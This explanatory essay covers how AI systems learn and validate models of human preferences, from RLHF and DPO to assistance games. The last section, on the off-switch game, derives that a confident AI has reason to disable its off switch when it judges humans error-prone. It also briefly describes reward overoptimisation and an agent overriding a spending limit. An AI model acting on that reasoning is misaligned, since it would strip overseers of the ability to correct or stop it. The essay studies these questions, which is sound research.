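# Learning and Validating Models of Human Preferences for AI Alignment

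## What a preference model is and what it means to validate one

A preference model is any representation, inside an AI system or alongside it, that predicts what a person or a group of people would prefer. It can be as small as a single number, such as the value in euros of an hour of a traveller's time, or as large as a neural network that scores a chatbot's answers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, build such models because much of what people want is hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its designers would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how they could. Rough substitutes for the real goal tend to lead to unwanted behaviour. In a textbook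 case, a vacuum robot that earns points for each bit of dirt it picks up scores highest by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again.

An assistant that books travel must learn how its user trades price against journey time, a matter of taste that few people could state as a formula. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about driving, where a designer would struggle to say exactly how much weight each consideration should get. The assistant must also never spend above a limit, say €250, without asking the user to confirm. This limit is a rule that the user can write down in a sentence and a computer can check.

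### The basic terms

Suppose the assistant finds three tickets for the same journey: a coach for €90 that takes nine hours, a train for €150 that takes five, and a flight for €240 that takes three. A preference is one person's ranking of two options. The notation $A \succ B$ means that the user prefers A to B. A utility function $u$ turns such rankings into numbers, so that $u(A) > u(B)$ exactly when $A \succ B$. A simple one for this traveller would be

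$$u = -\text{price} - w \times \text{hours},$$

where $w$ is what an hour is worth to them. If $w$ is €20, the coach scores −270, the train −250 and the flight −300, so the train wins. The entire preference model here is the number $w$ and the formula around it.

A person's preferences may not fit any utility function. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences satisfy four conditions, they fit a utility function, and a rational chooser maximises its average value. The person can compare any two options, and the rankings never run in a circle. If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change their order. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training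 chatbots on people's judgements, relies on this theorem to justify giving each answer a single score. He thinks that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because people's preferences drift while they are labelling and shift with the framing of the question. A utility function is therefore an assumption about the user, which may be useful even if it isn't true.

Booking a trip also usually takes several steps, and each one changes what the assistant can do next. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward which actions to take, has standard terms for describing this. The environment is everything the assistant acts on. It consists of states $s$ (which tickets are on sale, how much the assistant has spent, whether the user has confirmed), actions $a$ (search, wait, ask, pay), and transitions $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that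 action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, if the assistant waits overnight, the fare may drop or the last seat may sell.

A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives a number to each action in each state, with higher meaning better. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule by which the system picks its actions. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself: the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next response. The return is the total reward over a whole run,

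$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues used sums of reward to connect rewards back to preferences. In their definition, a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever its rewards add up to more.

Regret measures how much a policy loses by not being the best one. If $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy available, then

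$$\text{regret} = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi).$$

Both terms use the person's true reward function, whatever the system has learned. Suppose the traveller's true $w$ is €20. If the assistant has learned €100, it books the flight, and the regret is −250 − (−300) = 50, equivalent to €50 for the user. If it has learned €10, it books the coach, and the regret is 20. Calculated with the learned $w$, the regret would be zero in both cases.

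### Learning the model or writing the specification

One of the two main ways to tell the assistant what its user wants is to learn a preference model from data, such as past bookings, answers to "would you rather" questions, or a thumbs-up after the trip. In modern systems, the preference model is often a reward model, a neural network trained to act as a reward function by predicting human judgements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as a game supplies a score. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that a reward model replaces the environment in this role, and that the designers fit it to people's preferences.

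Learning a preference model requires a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their observed choices. A user who picks the coach over the train may value an hour at less than €15, but they may also have misread the arrival time or live next to the coach station. The data are the same in each case, so we need the choice model to infer a value of $w$ from them. RLHF usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Learning also requires assuming that the people who supplied the data are the ones whose preferences matter, and that their future choices will resemble their past ones.

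The other way is to write a specification. A formal specification is a statement in mathematical logic of which behaviours are acceptable. For the spending limit it might read

$$a = \text{pay}(x) \ \text{and} \ x > 250 \ \Rightarrow \ \text{confirmed}(s),$$

which has to hold at every step. (Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens over time.) People can also write specifications in ordinary language, such as "don't buy anything the user would be upset to find on their card". That sentence covers far more cases than the formula does, but someone or something has to interpret it, and in practice this is often another language model. Either way, the method takes for granted that whoever wrote the rule wrote the right one.

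The assistant could learn the spending limit as a penalty for large unconfirmed payments, but it would then weigh that penalty against everything else. Suppose the penalty is 100, $w$ is €20, and the user is asleep when the choice comes down to the last seat on a €300 flight that takes three hours or a €240 coach that takes fourteen. Buying the flight without asking scores −360 − 100 = −460, and the coach scores −520. The assistant therefore buys the flight, breaking a limit it was never supposed to break. The user's taste in tickets, on the other hand, is hard to write down as rules, because a list of which ticket to choose at which price would need another line for every new combination of fares, times and reasons for travelling.

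### From inverse reinforcement learning to chatbots

The learning route goes back to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (Russell, 1998), which posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, or working out from an agent's behaviour which reward function it is pursuing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for it and met a difficulty that is still unresolved: many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. (A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.) Its rule of thumb was to choose a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. One advantage of the approach, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that a reward function is compact and carries over to other agents and to somewhat different situations. For example, an assistant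 that has learned how much its user values an hour can use that value when choosing ferries, which it couldn't do if it had only copied the user's habit of booking the 7:40 train.

Inverse reinforcement learning requires demonstrations, but people can't demonstrate some tasks, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Christiano and colleagues instead had contractors watch pairs of video clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and choose the better one. One neural network fitted a reward function to their choices while a second learned to score well on it. The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds for an average comparison and between 30 minutes and 5 hours for a task, and the comparisons covered less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

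In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. Their 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores from the reward model. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These three stages became the standard recipe, although developers rarely run them just once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

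By late 2026, developers use preference models in post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) alongside rewards that a program can compute. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, divides post-training into imitation, tuning against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning against a program such as a unit test. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on tasks that a program can check, or that a judge grades against a rubric (a list of written criteria), is now a standard stage. A unit test is a small written specification, so developers now specify in writing a good deal of what they once left to a reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 dropped the reward model altogether because every training prompt had an unambiguous check and a learned reward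 would only have added noise.

Developers still use a learned judge for questions of taste. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave one of the models behind Nemotron 3.5 its chat skills mainly through RLHF, using newly collected preference data and a judge that scores each response on several rubrics. RLHF can also be done without new human labels, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) does this by training against an existing open reward model. Some developers use both written principles and human preferences on one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and also mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection".

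### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets a given specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which a verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. The tool returns yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. For the travel assistant, the inputs would be its program, a description of how booking sites and the user can behave, and the spending rule. A yes would mean that the assistant never pays more than €250 without a confirmation, as long as the booking sites and the user behave as described.

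Validation means showing that the specification, or the preference model, captures what people want. A yes from the verifier doesn't establish that. Suppose the assistant books a journey in two legs at €200 each. Each payment is under the limit, so the assistant never asks, and the user finds €400 gone. Or the user is stranded at night with a dead phone, the last seat home costs €260, and the assistant lets it go. The proof is correct in both stories. The rule was about single payments when the user cared about the trip, and it had no exception for an emergency that the user would gladly have paid to get out of. (A booking site that adds a €70 baggage fee after payment makes a different sort of trouble. There the rule may be fine, and the description of the environment was wrong.)

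More careful proving wouldn't have caught the two-leg problem. Someone had to think of the case, ask the user, or wait for the complaint. Seshia and colleagues note that good specifications are hard to write even in fields where formal verification has a strong record, and that it's unclear what a specification would look like for some components, such as the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects.

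A learned preference model also needs validating, and its errors are easier to miss. In the example of the coach, the train and the flight, an assistant that has learned that an hour is worth €40 to the user, when the true value is €20, still picks the train. Any value between €15 and €45 leads to the same choice, so a test on these three options can't detect the error. But if the options are a six-hour trip for €120 and a four-hour trip for €180, the assistant books the faster trip when the user wants the cheaper one. Correct predictions on the tested choices are evidence for a preference model, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether those choices could have exposed the error.

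Comparing the learned reward function with the true one would be simpler. Christiano and colleagues came close to this in some experiments by using video games and simulated robots that already had a score. They hid the score from the agent, trained it on human comparisons alone, and then checked how well it did on the hidden score. The backflip had no score, so they could only have people watch the videos and judge. They say the method would be useful in practice when the reward function is unknown, so the cleanest test is available mainly for tasks that don't need a preference model.

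InstructGPT had no hidden score to check against either, and Ouyang and colleagues compared people's judgements with other people's. They brought in labellers who had produced none of the training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. This is decent evidence that the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the people who trained it, but much weaker evidence that it reflects everyone else's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they left open how it would do with broader groups of users or on questions where people disagree.

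## Turning comparisons into a reward model

Developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between two responses to the same request, then train the policy to score well on it.

### Collecting and recording the pairs

For the travel assistant, developers would give the language model a request such as "get me to Lisbon by Friday evening", sample two itineraries from it, and ask an annotator which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people give comparisons more easily than scores, such as marks out of ten, and that comparisons are just as useful for learning. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. If both itineraries arrive on Saturday, the annotator picks the less bad one, and the label doesn't show that both missed the deadline.

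Developers try to use responses from the model they are training, or a close relative, because models write differently and the reward model has to be accurate on the text it will later score. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the models they had trained by imitation, using about 33,000 prompts. Their annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from one prompt are closely related, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them in as separate examples. They therefore averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs.

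Some information is lost when comparisons are recorded. Annotators often answer on a scale, for example five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only which option was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength of the preference by requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences, but dropped this in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. They discarded pairs that people said they couldn't compare, so their reward model never learned which pairs those were.

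### Fitting scores to the choices

To get from choices to scores, developers need a choice model, and the usual one is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If the two options have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives a train itinerary a score of 2 and a coach itinerary a score of 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers the train is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the gap between the scores. A 90% chance requires a gap of about 2.2, and a 99% chance requires about 4.6. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings similarly determines the expected result of a game, and a gap of 1 in reward scores corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

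The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the train, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the coach. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69 whichever they pick. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. Each comparison pushes the gap by an amount equal to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer, so picking the train pushes it up by 0.27 and picking the coach pushes it down by 0.73. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick the train, these pushes cancel at a gap of 1, and the scores settle there.

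The gap therefore reflects how often people choose one option over the other, and doesn't directly measure how much they care. If every annotator mildly prefers a window seat, widening the gap always lowers the loss. But the gap settles at about 0.4 when they split 60 to 40, even over something that would determine whether they enjoy the holiday.

The reward model is usually a slightly modified language model. As Lambert describes it, developers add a layer that outputs one number, which they read at the end of the response. They typically train the model for a single pass through the data, because more passes lead to overfitting.

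### Training the policy on the scores

The obvious next step would be to train the policy to get the highest score it can. But the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that pushes hard enough will find responses that score well for bad reasons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes language models that end up producing nonsense this way, and credits Jaques and colleagues with the standard remedy, proposed in 2019, of penalising the policy for moving away from a copy of the model it started as. The objective becomes

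$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

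The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability after training divided by its probability before. It is measured in nats and is zero if training has not changed the policy.

Suppose the starting model recommends the train and the coach equally often, with scores of 2 and 1 as before, and $\beta$ is 1. The unchanged model scores 1.5 on average and has no penalty. Always recommending the train scores 2 but has a penalty of 0.69 nats, for a total of 1.31, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. The best policy recommends the train 73% of the time, scoring 1.73 on average with a penalty of 0.11, for a total of 1.62. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy recommends the train 99.995% of the time. Depending on $\beta$, the same scores can therefore produce a policy that matches the split among annotators or one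 that almost never recommends the minority's choice.

In practice developers set $\beta$ low. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which it found could tolerate a weaker penalty. At 0.05, a one-point advantage in score is enough to outweigh a starting probability 485 million times smaller. (That is less drastic than it sounds, since any particular paragraph of text is extremely improbable to begin with.)

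*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty also keeps the policy's output close to the samples used to train the reward model. But the penalty measures only distance, so a shift towards honesty receives the same penalty as an equally large shift towards flattery. It therefore limits the damage from a wrong reward model without correcting it. The problem of overoptimisation is how far a policy can move before its real quality falls.

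Developers use reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete words, so they can't simply differentiate the objective. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves the policy in small steps. Ouyang and colleagues found that this training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language benchmarks, and that mixing in updates on ordinary pretraining text greatly reduced these declines.

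### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the score, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can be turned around to give the reward in terms of the policy:

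$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the earlier loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

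where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Developers can minimise this directly on the language model.

The train and the coach show what "implicit reward" means. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy raised the train's probability from 50% to 73% and lowered the coach's from 50% to 27%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, as the original scores did. The policy therefore contains a reward model, which anyone who also has the starting model can recover. Only the overall level of the scores is lost, and the comparisons never determined that. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a reward of this form can represent any set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could.

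In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO gives more weight to pairs that its implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO simplifies the pipeline but still assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it also keeps the KL constraint, through the reference model. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, it can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared.

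### Reward models that reason before they judge

A standard reward model outputs a number without reasons. Developers can instead have a language model write an assessment and then give a verdict, which is called a generative reward model or "LLM-as-a-judge". Lambert reproduces a well-known example of such a prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It contains a user's question and two answers, with instructions to compare the answers, explain the comparison briefly, and then choose A, B or a tie. The judge is also told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

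Given the coach and the train, such a judge might write that the coach saves €60 but takes four hours longer, that the user mentioned a dinner on arrival, and that the train is therefore better. Developers can use this verdict in place of a human label. They can also have the judge score each response against a rubric, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3.5. Some developers train models specifically for judging. Lambert writes that generative judges have tended to score lower than ordinary reward models on benchmarks, but this may be out of date, since NVIDIA used one for its chat training.

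A developer can check the written reasoning for errors, such as a reference to a dinner the user never mentioned. But a good explanation doesn't prove that the verdict came from it. A judge that compares only two responses at a time can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible for a reward model that gives each response one number. Developers who fit Bradley-Terry scores to the judge's verdicts make the same assumptions about the judge that they would otherwise make about people.

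### What the choice model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model puts every option on a single scale. If people choose the train over the coach 73% of the time, and the coach over the flight 73% of the time, each pair is about 1 apart in score. The train and the flight are then about 2 apart, so the model predicts that people choose the train over the flight 88% of the time, which a developer can test. But a traveller might choose the coach over the train because it's cheap, the train over the flight because it's less trouble, and the flight over the coach because nine hours is too long. No three scores fit those choices, and the best fit scores the options equally and predicts 50% for each pair.

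The model also assumes that how reliably people choose one option over another depends only on the difference in their scores, however easy or hard the options are to compare. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose the coach or a €150 train. Offered the same train at €150 or €151, they pick the cheaper ticket 99% of the time, so the model must score the €151 ticket 4.6 points lower. It then predicts that they would choose the coach over the €151 train 99% of the time, which is absurd because one extra euro should barely affect that choice. The two train tickets are easy to compare because they differ only in price, but the formula doesn't account for how easy a comparison is.

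Under the plain formula, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. When the gap is 10, a single mistake produces a loss of 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under theirs, so careless answers distort the scores much less.

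When annotators rank several responses at once, some developers use an extension called the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that a new option takes choices from the others in proportion to how often each was chosen. Suppose our traveller still splits evenly between train and coach, and a second coach company starts offering an identical trip. The model predicts that each option now gets a third of the choices, but the traveller would presumably still take the train half the time and one of the coaches the other half.

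Developers usually pool the answers of many annotators as if they came from one person. If half of the annotators rank a flight first, a train second and a coach last, and the other half rank them the opposite way, every pair splits evenly and all three options get the same score. The reward model then represents a person with no preference among the three, although every annotator had one.

### Do people judge results or decisions?

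When people compare clips of behaviour that last several steps, reward models usually also assume that their preferences depend on each clip's total reward. Christiano and colleagues put this total, called the partial return, into the Bradley-Terry formula, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes it as the common choice. The partial return doesn't account for the state in which a clip ends.

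*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two cars. The first is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so its partial return includes no crash penalty. The second has just escaped a crash with a scrape, and its partial return includes the penalty for the scrape. The formula ranks the first car higher, although most people would prefer the second.

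They proposed that people judge clips by regret, calculated for the decisions in the clip instead of for a whole policy. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s, a)$ the best expected return after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a clip $c$ is

$$\text{regret}(c) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and the chance of preferring clip 1 is $\sigma(\text{regret}(c_2) - \text{regret}(c_1))$. Suppose one clip shows the travel assistant paying €40 to reach a town from which the rest of the journey costs €200, and another shows it paying €90 to reach a town from which the rest costs €60. Judged by partial return, the first is better by 50. But the whole trip could have cost €150, so the first clip has a regret of 90 and the second has none.

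Knox and colleagues proved that if people's answers follow regret, and every possible pair of clips appears infinitely often, then any reward function that best fits the answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. Clips with only optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the highest-ranked clips are exactly the optimal ones. These clips determine which actions are optimal in each state, so two reward functions that produce the same ranking have the same optimal policies.

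Partial return carries no such guarantee. In one of their counterexamples, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is only worth taking if the win is worth more than 10. But annotators who always prefer the clip with the higher total will rank a win above safety and safety above a loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so their rankings can't show whether the agent should gamble. In another counterexample, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change what the agent learns to do. An agent that loses 1 per step should hurry to its goal, but if the constant turns that penalty into a bonus of 1, the agent will avoid the goal forever.

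The theorem is of little use unless people judge by regret, so the researchers tested whether they do, using a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move lost a few. They taught the scoring to people recruited online, asked each one to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and dropped those who had misunderstood the game. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret clearly fits better, but neither fits well. A model would get the same loss as partial return by giving each actual answer a probability of about 54%, and the same loss as regret by giving each about 57%.

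The difference mattered more for learning. With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model, while with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the partial return model, and without those pairs it led to worse driving than moving at random.

Regret also has drawbacks. It assumes that annotators can recognise a good decision, which gets less likely as tasks get harder. The learning algorithm also has to estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers. The choice between the two models makes little difference for a chatbot that gives one response at a time, but it matters when a system acts over many steps, as the travel assistant does.

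### Training people to fit the model

If people's answers don't match the choice model, developers can look for a better model or try to change the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests the second approach with the same delivery game. In one experiment, the researchers showed people each clip's partial return or regret. In another, they taught people to calculate and use one of these quantities, with practice rounds and feedback. They then taught people in the delivery game and tested them in a different game set in space. Finally, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "better decision-making" (for regret).

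The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule that the researchers were steering them towards, compared with a control group.

| Change | Rule | Control group | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
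| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Training and on-screen numbers had large effects on agreement with the intended rule, while rewording the question had a modest effect, and only for partial return. Agreement with regret often had less room to improve, because people in most of the control groups already followed it about 70% of the time. In another version of the game, which had random teleporting tunnels, rewording produced no significant gain in agreement with the intended rule.

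These experiments are small, with nine or ten people in each group except in the experiment that displayed the numbers. The researchers discarded the data of 19 out of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 out of 60 in the rewording experiment, which left mostly people who understood the game well. Their significance tests also treat hundreds of answers from the same few people as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

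Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aren't trying to change what people want, only how people express it. There is a reasonable case for this. A doctor who asks a patient to rate pain from 0 to 10 also has to explain the scale, and the explanation makes the answers more informative. In the delivery game the researchers knew the true rewards, so they could check whether the new answers led to better reward functions, and in most conditions they did. (Training towards partial return was an exception, apparently because the clips lacked pairs in which one journey ended early. Adding 50 artificial pairs of that kind helped.)

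But the trained groups were applying a rule they had been taught, not really reporting preferences. The researchers asked the partial return group which path had the highest score so far, and told them not to choose a path because it looked promising for later. When asked how often they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, the partial return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group averaged 6.3. So training towards regret seems to have helped people apply a standard they mostly accepted, which is close to measuring their preferences better. Training towards partial return got people to apply a standard they had real doubts about, which is closer to shaping their answers.

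Nobody knows a real traveller's true reward function. If developers teach annotators to judge itineraries by price and hours so far, the annotators' answers will fit the model better even if they also care about arriving rested. A good fit then shows only that the annotators learned what they were taught. To find out whether the reward model had improved, the developers would need evidence unaffected by that training, such as whether travellers were glad they took the recommended trips.

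## Learning a person's goal while acting on their behalf

Developers usually finish a reward model before anyone uses the assistant they train with it. A user who asks for a ticket to Lisbon therefore gets an assistant that was trained on other people's choices and was not rewarded for finding out whether this user is different. Instead, an assistant could assign a probability to each goal the user might have and revise those probabilities as it works.

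### Working back from behaviour to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, supplies the method for revising them. In its Bayesian form it needs a prior (the probabilities before any behaviour comes in) and a choice model. The usual choice model is

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, a; \theta)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for whatever is unknown about the person's goal, $Q$ is the best return still available after action $a$ if the goal is $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. With only two options this is the Bradley-Terry model again.

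Suppose an hour is worth either €10 or €20 to our traveller, with equal probability, and $\beta$ is 0.05 per euro. Offered the €90 coach, the €150 train and the €240 flight, they would take the train 27% of the time if an hour is worth €10, and 69% of the time if it is worth €20. If they take the train, the probability that an hour is worth €20 to them rises from 50% to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.27), or 72%. If they choose the train from the same three options twice more, it rises to 87% and then 95%.

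But if the traveller's employer forbids coaches and flights, those three bookings provide no information about the value of an hour, and the calculation still gives 95%. Even with a perfect choice model, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The method also assumes that the person acts alone while the system watches. People who know that an assistant is learning from them can deliberately teach it, and the assistant can ask them questions.

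### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but only the human knows the goal $\theta$. The human's policy can therefore depend on $\theta$, while the assistant's can depend only on what it has observed so far. The best pair of policies maximises the expected return, averaged over the goals the human might have.

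*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2014 work on "hidden-goal" decision problems and to a 2016 paper that called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a name still in use. The assistant's success depends on a goal it can't see, so learning more about that goal can be worth some effort.

Suppose the travel assistant gains 10 points for the right booking, loses 10 points for the wrong one, and loses 1 point for asking the user. If it is right with probability $p$, booking straight away earns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ points on average. Asking guarantees the right booking, so it earns $10 - 1 = 9$ points. The assistant should therefore ask whenever $20p - 10 < 9$, which is when it is less than 95% sure.

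That 95% threshold depends on the user always answering correctly. Suppose the user is in a hurry and answers correctly only 80% of the time, but the assistant still treats the answers as always correct. At 90% sure, the assistant asks and follows the answer, which is worth $20 \times 0.8 - 10 - 1 = 5$. Booking straight away would have been worth 8. With the right model of the user and two possible bookings, the assistant would ask only when it was less than 75% sure, because above that the answer is too unreliable to justify asking.

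Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. If the user always taps the top option on the screen, and the assistant treats each tap as an independent answer that is 80% reliable, three taps raise its confidence in a goal from 50% to 98% without providing any evidence of what the user wants.

### Why an uncertain system might accept correction

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied similar reasoning to whether a system would let people turn it off. Their robot has an action available that is worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, and the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The argument needs five premises:

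1. The robot's only aim is to get as much value as possible for the human.
2. The robot gives some probability to $U$ being positive and some to its being negative.
3. The human knows which it is, and presses the switch exactly when $U$ is negative.
4. Waiting costs nothing.
5. The robot can't learn about $U$ in any other way.

Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is more than the robot can expect from acting at once or switching itself off. If a non-refundable booking has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, making it at once is worth 8 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the user stops the bad bookings. Waiting is better only because the user's decision depends on $U$. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

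The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence it is 0.1 instead of 1, and at 100% it is zero. A robot that is certain is indifferent between waiting and acting if the human never makes mistakes, and has a reason to disable the switch if the human might make one. If the user makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, the robot should wait only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than its own probability of being wrong. For example, a robot that is 99% sure should defer only to people who make fewer than one mistake in a hundred decisions.

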